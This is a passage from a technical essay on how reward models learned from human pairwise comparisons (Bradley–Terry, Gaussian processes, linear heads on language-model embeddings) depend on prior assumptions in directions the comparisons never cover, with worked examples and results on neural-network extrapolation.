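# How much a learned reward depends on its prior where humans made no comparisons

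## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and where the prior enters

A reward model is a function that scores each of a machine's behaviours. Developers fit it to human judgements of which behaviours are better. For a chatbot, the behaviours are answers to prompts. In one example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements, a user asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so a recent source is worth checking. The user preferred the longer answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses this pair as its running example.

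Suppose that all the comparisons look like this one, with short factual answers on both sides, and that the fitted model is then used to score a reply containing a computer program. The model still returns a score, even though nobody compared a program with anything, and that score matters because developers then train the chatbot towards high scores. The score comes partly from the comparisons and partly from the prior, which is the set of assumptions in place before anyone compared anything. The prior dependence of a score is how much it changes when the prior changes and the comparisons stay the same.

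### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is one judgement that one of two behaviours is better than the other. Turning a pile of comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

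$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. If the judgements are independent, the likelihood of a dataset is the product of these probabilities over all comparisons. Fitting the model means looking for rewards that make this product large. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Ford with showing in 1957 when comparisons determine the scores, and Springall with making the scores a linear function of features in 1973.

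The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward changes no choice probability. With language models, the two answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, so one can add a different constant for each prompt and fit the data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model's scores are not absolute measurements. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't determine even the difference between a poem's score and a program's score.

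### Priors over functions

A Bayesian learner begins with a probability distribution over possible rewards, called the prior. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the comparisons and rescales the result to get the posterior, which is the distribution over rewards given those comparisons. Since a reward is a function, the prior and posterior are both distributions over functions.

The Gaussian process is a standard way of writing one down. Pick any finite list of behaviours. A Gaussian process assumes that their rewards jointly follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions), whose averages come from a mean function, usually zero everywhere, and whose covariances come from a kernel. The kernel $k(a,b)$ gives the strength with which the rewards of behaviours $a$ and $b$ vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential,

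$$k(a,b) = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s$ sets how far rewards typically stray from their mean and the lengthscale $\ell$ sets how far apart two behaviours must be before their rewards are nearly unrelated. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, a toolbox for tuning walking robots and exoskeletons, describe the lengthscale as the expected "wiggliness" of the reward.

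*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives an example in which Alice compares 19 pairs of whole-degree room temperatures between 10 and 25 °C, none of which includes 18 degrees. With a lengthscale of 1.5 degrees, the posterior for the difference in reward between 20 and 18 degrees covers both signs, so it is unclear which Alice prefers. Alice's answers about 16 and 19 give a little information about 18, because the kernel correlates the rewards of nearby temperatures. A much longer lengthscale would correlate them more strongly, and a much shorter one would leave the estimate at 18 almost entirely dependent on the prior.

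Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, brought the method to robots. Their behaviours are trajectories, each summarised by a few features such as speed. They replace the logistic curve with the similar-looking cumulative Gaussian, and they pin the reward to zero at one arbitrary point, which costs nothing because a constant shift has no effect on choices. The exact posterior has no convenient formula, so they approximate it with another Gaussian process. For a new trajectory the estimated reward is then

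$$\mu_* = k_*^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{f},$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ holds the estimated rewards of the compared trajectories, $K$ their kernel values with one another, and $k_*$ their kernel values with the new one. The prior enters here in plain sight. Far from every compared trajectory the entries of $k_*$ are all close to zero, and the estimate falls back to the prior mean of zero whatever people answered.

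Their user study shows how much the choice of function class can rule out. Ten people each assigned private scores to eight targets, then taught a robot arm to play a variant of mini-golf with those targets. The reward could depend only on the speed and angle of the shot. A reward that is linear in those two features has its maximum near a corner of the robot's range, so it can be highest for a hard shot to the left but never for a moderate shot down the middle. Assuming linearity therefore gives every reward that peaks in the middle a prior probability of zero, which no number of comparisons can raise. After 15 questions, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of people's choices on a test set, and the linear model predicted 62%.

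That gap reflects both the reward model and the choice of questions, because each method chose its own questions, and a Gaussian process with random questions also reached only 62%. People's ratings of the final shot separate the two causes better. On a nine-point scale, they gave 6.9 to the Gaussian process that chose its questions, 5.1 to the one with random questions and 3.4 to the linear model.

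*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) still uses this approach. It puts a Gaussian process over language models themselves, so a user's verdict on one model carries over to similar models the user has never tried.

### The queried region

When the reward is linear, we can say exactly which questions the comparisons help answer. Let $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of numerical features of the answer and $\eta$ is a list of weights. Each compared pair then affects the likelihood only through its feature difference $d_i = \phi(x_i,y_{i1}) - \phi(x_i,y_{i2})$. Liu and colleagues note that fitting the weights becomes logistic regression on these differences.

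A direction $v$ in feature space is unqueried if no compared pair differs along it, that is, if $v^\top d_i = 0$ for every pair. Adding any multiple of $v$ to the weights leaves every choice probability in the dataset unchanged. The queried region is the span of the $d_i$, the set of all their weighted sums. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proves, for a somewhat more general model, that the comparisons determine the weights if and only if this span is the whole space.

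Under this definition, politeness is unqueried if every answer in the dataset is equally polite, because no pair differs in it. Even a thousand more pairs might cover no new directions if they resemble the existing ones. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, estimate from pairwise choices how much a user cares about each of 16 to 29 measures of quality, and they point out that $n$ comparisons cover at most $n$ independent directions and may cover far fewer.

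They also prove what happens to the rest. Split the weights into a part $u$ inside the queried region and a part $v$ outside it. For any prior on the weights that is independent of the noise level in people's choices, and any set of comparisons $D$,

$$p(v \mid u, D) = p(v \mid u).$$

Given $u$, the part of the reward that the comparisons inform, the posterior for the unqueried part $v$ is the same as its prior. The marginal distribution of $v$ can still change. For example, if the prior assumes that people who care about accuracy tend to care about honesty too, evidence about accuracy will shift the estimate for honesty. The size and direction of this shift come from the assumed correlation, which the comparisons have not tested, even though the shift looks like learning.

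The same problem arises in Bayesian inference generally. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, illustrates it with an HIV survey of 787 people in which 36 test results were missing. Without an assumption about why results go missing, the survey contains no information about the share of positives among those 36. A learner who starts with a uniform prior for that share ends with a uniform posterior, and surveying millions of people would not change this.

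A new answer usually differs from the old ones partly inside the queried region and partly outside it. The comparisons constrain the part of the score difference that comes from inside the region, and the rest depends on the prior.

The definition is less precise for a language model. Liu and colleagues list feature vectors with from 768 entries (the small GPT-2) to 12,288 (GPT-3), and the entries have no preassigned meanings. With far more comparisons than entries, the differences may well span the whole space, leaving no direction strictly unqueried. Yet the compared pairs may differ so slightly along some directions that the data hardly constrain the weight there. Training usually changes the features too, so the space in which coverage is measured changes as the model learns. And two answers that differ by a single "not" may be close together under one feature map and far apart under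 another. A claim that an answer is "far from the data" therefore depends on a feature map and a measure of distance, even if neither is stated.

### What stands in for the prior in a neural network

To build an ordinary neural reward model, developers take a pretrained language model (the base model), replace its output layer with a new layer, or head, that returns a single number, and train the result on comparisons. They don't specify a kernel, but the score of an answer that nobody compared still depends on the architecture, the head, the initial weights, the pretraining, any regularisation, and the training algorithm.

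People use the word "prior" loosely for all of these. In the narrow sense, a prior is a probability distribution that one updates with Bayes' rule. In the wide sense, it is anything that favours some rewards over others when the comparisons are the same, which machine learning researchers usually call inductive bias. The two differ even for a network with a proper prior over its weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports Wilson and Izmailov's view that one must also consider how the prior divides its probability over the functions that the weights compute, and that this division is the inductive bias.

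Regularisation comes closest to a prior in the narrow sense. Adding a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights gives the same answer as taking the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Even compared pairs need some restraint of this kind, because when each pair has one label and the model can fit them all, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gaps between winners and losers grow without limit. *ResponseRank* attributes the finite gaps seen in practice to inductive biases, including the smoothness of neural networks.

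An architecture defines a set of functions but assigns them no probabilities. A rule for drawing the initial weights at random gives a probability distribution over those functions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes work by Mingard and colleagues, who sampled the weights of a small network at random and found that the resulting true-or-false functions were mostly simple, and that the choice of sampling distribution made little difference. A new head with random starting weights also introduces a distribution over functions. But ordinary training doesn't apply Bayes' rule to these distributions. It may transform, preserve or erase them, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much survives.

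Pretraining is a prior only by analogy, since it supplies a single starting point for the weights and no distribution around it. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022) turns the result of pretraining into a distribution over weights, and finds that this makes later training more data-efficient than using the starting point alone. Even a single starting point can matter a good deal. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) shows that, in a network with a linear feature layer, gradient training leaves the features unchanged in every direction orthogonal to the training inputs. If an answer differs from the training inputs in such a direction, the retrained head scores it using features that still date from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that released reward models also inherit value biases from pretraining.

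The training algorithm also acts like a prior, and in simple cases the match is exact. For linear models with more parameters than data, *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) proves that stochastic gradient descent on a distribution over weights behaves like a penalty on moving away from the prior. No such result covers a full-size reward model. Standard reward models also give only a single score, as *RewardUQ* (2026) notes, so their users don't see the wide posterior that might have warned them of the prior's influence.

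### Noise, wrong choice models and thin data

A reward model can be wrong for reasons unrelated to unqueried directions. Imagining ten times as many comparisons of the same kinds is one way to distinguish these errors from those caused by unqueried directions.

If the problem is too few comparisons inside the queried region, the prior affects what is learned from a small dataset, but its effect fades as comparisons are added. Benavoli and Azzimonti raise Alice's comparisons from 19 to 40, still without the pair of 18 and 20 degrees, and the model becomes almost certain that Alice prefers 20. Shen and colleagues prove a general version for their setting that when the feature differences span the whole space, the posterior converges to a single answer from any prior that rules nothing out.

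Some labels are noisy because people misclick, or can't tell two similar answers apart and pick one anyway. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some of this noise, and random errors average out as labels accumulate.

A wrong model of how people choose is worse, because more data increase confidence in a wrong answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry fails when preferences are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) or when annotators want different things. Shen and colleagues show that, with a wrong choice model, the estimate settles on the closest available fit, which depends on the pairs people saw.

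*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who sometimes don't look closely and fall back on a default, such as picking the longer answer. It shows that for any candidate reward, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice frequencies exactly. The choices therefore don't identify the reward, even for the pairs that people compared. Fixing this requires restrictions or evidence that separate reward from inattention. A prior over rewards won't provide these by itself, and neither will a larger network.

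Collecting more comparisons inside the queried region does not change how much the learned reward depends on the prior outside it. If humans compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the prior still determines the difference in reward between a poem and a program, even with ten times as many comparisons.

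## Worked calculations: the same comparisons under different priors

With two features and a Gaussian prior, we can calculate how much of a learned reward comes from the prior in a few lines of algebra. Similar algebra, with thousands of features, applies to a common way of adding a reward head to a language model.

### A feature that never varies

Suppose the reward of an answer depends on its accuracy $a$ and its politeness $b$,

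$$r = w_1 a + w_2 b,$$

and the two answers in every compared pair are equally polite. People see a great many pairs in which one answer is a full unit more accurate, and they choose the more accurate one 88% of the time. Since $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, the Bradley–Terry model puts $w_1$ at 2. With enough pairs, the variance around that value is negligible. Politeness is therefore unqueried.

The prior on the two weights is Gaussian, with means of 0, variances of 1 and correlation $\rho$. A positive $\rho$ amounts to assuming that people who care a lot about accuracy also tend to care about politeness. A negative $\rho$ amounts to assuming that they tend to find politeness a waste of time. Any such pair of weights can be written as

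$$w_2 = \rho\, w_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; z,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable independent of $w_1$. The comparisons change the distribution of $w_1$ and leave that of $z$ alone. Taking the mean and variance of both sides gives

$$E[w_2 \mid D] = \rho\, E[w_1 \mid D], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w_2 \mid D) = (1-\rho^2) + \rho^2\, \mathrm{Var}(w_1 \mid D).$$

With $w_1$ known to be 2, the weight on politeness has mean $2\rho$ and variance $1-\rho^2$.

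The first new answer, A, has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so it scores 2 under every prior. The second, B, is slightly less accurate and much more polite, with $a=0.8$ and $b=1$, so its expected score is $1.6 + 2\rho$.

| Prior correlation $\rho$ | Mean of $w_2$ | Standard deviation of $w_2$ | Score of A | Score of B | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 2 | 2.6 | 76% |
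| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 34% |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.6 | 5% |

The ranking flips at $\rho = 0.2$, which is a weak correlation. A developer is unlikely to have firm grounds for choosing 0.1 over 0.3.

The usual ways of choosing between models don't help here. Bayesian model selection compares priors by their evidence, which is the probability that each prior gave to the observed choices. The choices depend only on $w_1$, so $w_2$ integrates out:

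$$p(D \mid \rho) = \int p(D \mid w_1) \left[\int p(w_1, w_2 \mid \rho)\, dw_2\right] dw_1 = \int p(D \mid w_1)\, \mathcal{N}(w_1; 0, 1)\, dw_1.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $\rho$, so every correlation has the same evidence, whatever people chose and however many pairs they saw. Held-out tests on pairs with equal politeness can't distinguish the correlations either, because the predicted choice probability depends only on the posterior for $w_1$, which doesn't contain $\rho$. Accuracy, log loss and calibration on these pairs are therefore identical for a model that ranks B first and one that ranks it last.

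One could treat $\rho$ as unknown and give it its own prior. The evidence is the same for every $\rho$, so the posterior for $\rho$ equals its prior. With a uniform prior from −1 to 1, the expected weight on politeness is 0 and A wins. The variance of that weight is $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{4}{3} = 2$, where the first term is the average of $1-\rho^2$ and the second is the variance of $2\rho$. The variance was 1 before any comparison. Learning that people care strongly about accuracy has increased the uncertainty about politeness, because a large $w_1$ now multiplies an unknown $\rho$.

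### One comparison and three kernels

The same thing happens when the reward is a smooth function instead of a weighted sum. Suppose behaviours lie on a line and our only data is that behaviour 1 is better than behaviour 0 by exactly one unit of reward, so $f(1) - f(0) = 1$. We want to estimate $f(3) - f(1)$, which is how much better or worse behaviour 3 is than behaviour 1.

A Gaussian process on $f$ implies a Gaussian distribution on differences of $f$. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give the covariance between two such differences:

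$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(u)-f(v),\; f(u')-f(v')\big) = k(u,u') + k(v,v') - k(u,v') - k(v,u').$$

For two Gaussian quantities with mean zero, the best prediction of one from the other is the observed value times the covariance, divided by the variance of the observed quantity. Here the observed value is 1, so

$$E[f(3)-f(1)] = \frac{k(3,1) + k(1,0) - k(3,0) - k(1,1)}{k(1,1) + k(0,0) - 2k(1,0)}.$$

With a squared-exponential kernel of scale $s = 1$ and lengthscale 1, behaviours at distances of 1, 2 and 3 have kernel values of 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. The numerator is $0.135 + 0.607 - 0.011 - 1 = -0.269$ and the denominator is $2 - 1.213 = 0.787$, so the prediction is −0.34. With a lengthscale of 3, the kernel values are 0.946, 0.801 and 0.607. The numerator is then 0.140 and the denominator is 0.108, so the prediction is +1.30. The linear kernel $k(x,x') = xx'$ allows only straight lines through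 zero. Its numerator is 2 and its denominator is 1, so the prediction is +2.

| Kernel | Variance of $f(1)-f(0)$ | Covariance with $f(3)-f(1)$ | Predicted $f(3)-f(1)$ | Probability that 3 beats 1, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, lengthscale 1 | 0.787 | −0.269 | −0.34 | 41% |
| Squared exponential, lengthscale 3 | 0.108 | 0.140 | +1.30 | 82% |
| Linear | 1 | 2 | +2 | 100% |

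The only thing known is that reward went up, but the prediction can still be negative because the squared-exponential prior pulls expected reward back towards zero away from the data. The prior is centred on zero, so it splits the observed gap evenly, with $f(1)$ at 0.5 and $f(0)$ at −0.5. With a lengthscale of 1, expected reward has fallen to 0.16 by behaviour 3, and $0.16 - 0.5 = -0.34$. With a lengthscale of 3, expected reward reaches 1.80 at behaviour 3 and is still climbing, but it later falls, and from about behaviour 7.4 onwards it is also lower than at behaviour 1. The linear kernel predicts one more unit of reward per step indefinitely.

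As they stand, the three kernels don't have equal evidence. A lengthscale of 3 with $s=1$ makes a gap of 1 between neighbours very unlikely, so its evidence is about 20 times lower than that of lengthscale 1. This difference is an artefact of the scale. Multiplying a kernel by $s^2$ multiplies the numerator and denominator of the predicted mean by the same factor, so the mean doesn't change. If we choose $s^2$ separately for each kernel so that $f(1)-f(0)$ has a variance of 1, all three give the observation the same probability density, 0.242. That variance also maximises the evidence for a gap of 1, so a developer who tuned each kernel's scale by maximum evidence would find the three kernels tied.

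Rescaling does change the error bars. Afterwards the standard deviation of $f(3)-f(1)$ is about 1.4 under both squared-exponential kernels, which gives the probabilities in the last column. Under the linear kernel it is zero, because one exact difference determines the slope, and the slope determines every other difference. Houlsby and colleagues choose each new question by finding the comparison for which plausible rewards give the most conflicting predictions. Under the linear kernel, the predictions would be the same for every comparison, so this method would give no reason to ask about behaviour 3.

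More comparisons between 0 and 1 could break this tie, which no number of equally polite answers could do for $\rho$. Suppose we also learn that $f(0.5) - f(0) = 0.8$, where all three kernels predicted 0.5. With the scales set as above, the new value is 1.4 standard deviations from the prediction for a lengthscale of 1 and about four for a lengthscale of 3, and it rules out the straight line completely. The data therefore favour the short lengthscale and its forecast that behaviour 3 is worse than behaviour 1. But this result depends on the squared-exponential kernel having one lengthscale everywhere. A kernel with a short lengthscale up to behaviour 1 and a long one beyond it could fit the same observations equally well and give a different forecast, so comparisons between 0 and 1 inform the forecast for behaviour 3 only if we assume that the reward varies in a similar way in both regions.

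Even a choice made for convenience can change the prediction. Bıyık and colleagues remove the free constant from the reward by replacing $k(x,x')$ with $k(x,x') - k(x,p)\,k(p,x')$, which is the squared-exponential prior conditioned on a reward of zero at a reference behaviour $p$. This changes which rewards are likely, though it excludes no set of preferences. With a lengthscale of 1 and the reference at behaviour 0, the observation fixes $f(1)$ at 1 instead of 0.5, the expected value of $f(3)$ is 0.20, and the predicted difference $f(3) - f(1)$ drops from −0.34 to −0.80.

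The two-feature example is itself a Gaussian process with kernel $aa' + bb' + \rho(ab' + a'b)$, so choosing a correlation between weights is one way of choosing a kernel.

### A linear head on a language model's embeddings

Developers sometimes freeze a language model and train only a linear reward head on top of it. The frozen model turns a prompt and answer into an embedding $z$, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and the head returns $r = \theta^\top z$. In the Bayesian version, the weights have the prior $\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda^{-1} I)$, so they are independent, each with variance $1/\lambda$.

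Bradley–Terry choices don't give an exact Gaussian posterior, so *RewardUQ* uses the Laplace approximation. It finds the peak $\hat\theta$ of the posterior and fits a Gaussian whose spread matches the curvature there. The curvature is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior:

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

Here $d_i$ is the embedding of the preferred answer in pair $i$ minus that of the rejected one, and $p_i$ is the probability the fitted model gives to the choice the person made. The posterior covariance of the weights is $H^{-1}$, and the standard deviation of a score is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$.

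Let $v$ be an unqueried direction of length 1, so that $v^\top d_i = 0$ for every $i$. Multiplying $H$ by $v$ wipes out every term in the sum and leaves

$$Hv = \lambda v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad H^{-1}v = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\, v \qquad \text{and} \qquad v^\top H^{-1} v = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The variance along $v$ is the one the prior started with. The same goes for the mean. At the peak of the posterior the gradient is zero, which gives

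$$\lambda \hat\theta = \sum_i (1-p_i)\, d_i.$$

The fitted weights are therefore a weighted sum of the embedding differences. Their component along $v$ is zero, the same as the prior mean.

Most directions in a real embedding probably fall between fully queried and unqueried, and weak coverage reduces their variance slowly. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and there are 1,000 pairs that differ only along $v$, each close to an even choice. The variance along $v$ falls from 1 to 0.004 if the two embeddings in each pair are one unit apart, but only to 0.62 if they are 0.05 apart. Close calls also reduce the variance more than easy ones, because the Hessian weights each pair by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.0475 for a choice the model predicts with 95% confidence.

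The experiments in *RewardUQ* set these factors to 1 for every pair, so that new pairs can be added to $H$ without recomputing the old ones. Since the true factor is never above 0.25, this overstates each comparison's contribution at least fourfold. Retuning $\lambda$ and the width of the error bars can make up for a uniform factor of four, but it can't recover the difference between easy and hard choices. The variance along an unqueried direction is $1/\lambda$ with or without the factors.

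A prior that treats all embedding directions alike can still correlate the weights on different features, because the base model determines which directions those features lie along. Suppose that one more unit of accuracy moves the embedding by a vector $m_1$, and one more unit of politeness moves it by $m_2$, both of length 1. The implied weights on the two features are $w_1 = \theta^\top m_1$ and $w_2 = \theta^\top m_2$. Under this prior, their correlation is $m_1^\top m_2$, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This is the $\rho$ of the two-feature example, here set by pretraining rather than chosen by the developer. With a base model whose cosine is 0.5, answer B ranks ahead of A. With one whose cosine is −0.5, A ranks ahead, even though both heads have the same formal prior and the same comparisons.

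*RewardUQ* finds that the choice of base model matters a lot for heads on frozen embeddings. The heads did considerably better on its combined score for accuracy and confidence with embeddings from Skywork's reward models than with those from the general-purpose Qwen 3 models. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embeddings' geometry, because Skywork's developers had already fine-tuned their models on about 26 million preference pairs.

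Two answers can be ranked with certainty even when each score is uncertain. In the two-feature example, $w_1$ is known to be 2 and $w_2$ still has its prior variance of 1. If two answers are equally polite at $b=1$ but have accuracies of 1 and 0, each score has a standard deviation of 1, but their difference is exactly 2 because the politeness terms cancel. Ranking two answers therefore depends on the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, $\sqrt{(z-z')^\top H^{-1}(z-z')}$, rather than on the standard deviation of each score.

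### Weights inside a network

In Bayesian linear regression and Gaussian process regression, the peak of the posterior and its average give the same prediction, so a developer who keeps only the most probable weights loses only the error bars. In a network with several trained layers, the peak and the average can give different predictions.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows this with images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. These pixels have the value zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them never affect a training prediction. If such a weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior equals its prior. The paper also proves this for any direction in which the training inputs don't vary, provided that the first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors.

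Now suppose a corrupted test image has a nonzero value $x$ in the corner pixel. The single best-fitting network ignores the pixel because its idle weight is zero, the peak of the prior. The Bayesian average covers many networks, each with its own random weight for that pixel. In a linear model the random contributions would cancel, but a ReLU unit returns $\max(0, \cdot)$ of its input, so it keeps the positive contributions and drops the negative ones. If the unit has no other input and the weight has standard deviation $\alpha$, its average output is $\alpha|x|/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\,\alpha|x|$. The pixel therefore shifts the average prediction, even though the training data contain no information about it.

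The effect was large in practice. On photographs corrupted by pixelation, a Bayesian average of ResNet-20 networks got 44% right, while the single best-fitting network got 69%. The Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points better on clean images. These networks are image classifiers, and they are small by today's standards because accurate sampling from the posterior takes an extreme amount of computation, but the proof about idle weights doesn't depend on network size.

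The prior also produces the zero in the best-fitting network, by penalizing large weights. Izmailov and colleagues point out that without this penalty, gradient descent leaves an idle weight at its random starting value.

They propose a prior whose variance in each direction follows the variance of the training inputs, so that weights on features that never varied stay close to zero. This improved accuracy on most of the corrupted images. The same assumption would be riskier for a reward model. A corner pixel is irrelevant to which digit someone wrote, but if every answer in a preference dataset is harmless, harmfulness never varies either, and the reward model would treat it as something people don't care about.

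### What networks do far from their data

For very wide networks the link to kernels is exact. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, start from an established result about networks trained to convergence with squared loss and small steps. As the width goes to infinity, the prediction at a new input $x$, averaged over random initialisations, becomes

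$$E[f(x)] = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\, Y,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and targets. This is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, the same formula that Bıyık and colleagues use for new trajectories. The kernel $\Theta$, known as the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the architecture. Choosing an architecture in this limit therefore means choosing a kernel, just as in the example with three behaviours.

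A single network also keeps part of the random function it started with. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 small networks that differed only in their random seed. The training data had two kinds of example: input 0 with label 0 and input 1 with label 1. All 100 networks learned both, but their predictions varied widely with the seed between 0 and 1, where there were no training inputs. When the researchers added a little noise to the training inputs, so that some fell into the gap, the networks agreed much better. So an input can lie between two training inputs and still be outside the data.

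The best-known result about what happens further out is by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. Take a straight ray from the origin in direction $v$ and follow it outwards. For large $t$, they prove,

$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v\, h,$$

so the network becomes a straight line along the ray, with a slope $\beta_v$ that depends on the training data and the direction. The gap between the actual slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof covers ReLU networks with two layers, squared loss and the infinite-width limit. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the straight line set in almost immediately outside the training range, and a linear fit to the predictions there always had an $R^2$ above 0.99.

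If the true function is linear, a straight line is the right continuation, but the network may still get the slope wrong. Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network recovers a linear target from enough data if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input dimension constant in the training data, or let some dimensions take only positive values, the networks extrapolated badly. For a linear reward, the feature differences only need to span the space. A ReLU network needs data in both direction $v$ and direction $-v$, because its slopes in the two directions can differ.

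Other architectures extrapolate differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, changing only the activation function. All of them fitted the training range almost exactly. Outside it, the ReLU network continued in a straight line, and the sigmoid network, whose units have bounded outputs, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Of the 15 networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, 14 grew without bound on both sides. GELU itself is flat on one side and rises on the other, but units with positive and negative input weights dominated at opposite ends. At $x = 200$, where the true value is 40,000, one of these networks returned 1,100.

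Ziomek and colleagues changed a different part of the network, layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in a layer to a standard mean and spread. They prove that for wide, fully connected ReLU networks without it, some training set always makes the average prediction grow without limit. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the average prediction stays bounded for every training set and every input. They then trained small networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms to predict a structural property, and tested them on held-out small proteins and on larger ones. The two designs scored almost the same on the small proteins, with an $R^2$ of 0.58 without normalisation and 0.59 to 0.60 with it, but differed much more on the large ones, with 0.31 without and 0.50 with.

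The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues also show that a network with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still give unbounded outputs. Gradient descent from a standard random initialisation doesn't reach those weights in the infinite-width limit.

A result published three years after the one on straight lines seems to contradict it. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant. The constant is usually close to the single best guess one could make without looking at the input, such as the average label under squared loss. They saw this on eight datasets of images and text, with convolutional networks and transformers and three loss functions. Unfamiliar inputs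 produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the accumulated biases, which were close to that best guess. The pattern failed for adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict exactly when it holds.

The two results concern different kinds of departure from the data. Xu and colleagues let the size of the input go to infinity. Kang and colleagues added noise to photographs or replaced them with sketches, and their supporting theorems assume that inputs have a length of at most 1. The networks differ too. Rocha and colleagues expect straight-line growth in networks with unbounded outputs, few input dimensions and no normalisation, and drift to a constant in networks with many input dimensions and either normalisation or a bounded output. Ziomek and colleagues add that with very many input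 dimensions the kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size, so a network could be flat there and still become a sloping line much further out. A network that levels off permanently fits both descriptions, because a constant is a straight line with a slope of zero.

Language reward models look more like the second case. Their inputs are high-dimensional, and transformers normally contain normalisation layers. If the last of these sits just before a linear head, the score can't exceed a fixed bound for any answer. But the bound doesn't determine which of two unfamiliar answers scores higher.

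Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested reward models by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to score answers to quiz questions as correct (1) or incorrect (0). They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the model did on it before fine-tuning. In the training data, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version and all incorrect in the other. As new questions became less familiar, the scores moved towards 1 in the first version and towards 0 in the second, whether or not the answers were correct. So the fallback score came from the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data, and pretraining determined which examples were unfamiliar.

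Those reward models learned from labels of 0 and 1, which determine a best constant guess, but comparisons don't determine one because they only constrain differences in score. Suppose that a model trained on comparisons gives unfamiliar answers a score near some fallback level. Raising the scores of all the compared answers by 3 without changing the fallback would leave every choice probability in the dataset the same, but an unfamiliar answer might go from better than most to worse than most. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty to its ensembles of reward heads that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. If the fallback level is also zero, the penalty places an unfamiliar answer somewhere in the middle of the ranking, without any human judgement about whether it belongs there.

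## Theorems on what comparisons leave undecided

The fallback level of a reward model is one of several things that no number of comparisons can determine. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what several kinds of data leave undetermined. It assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose, so any remaining ambiguity comes from the kind of data.

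### Rewards that produce the same data

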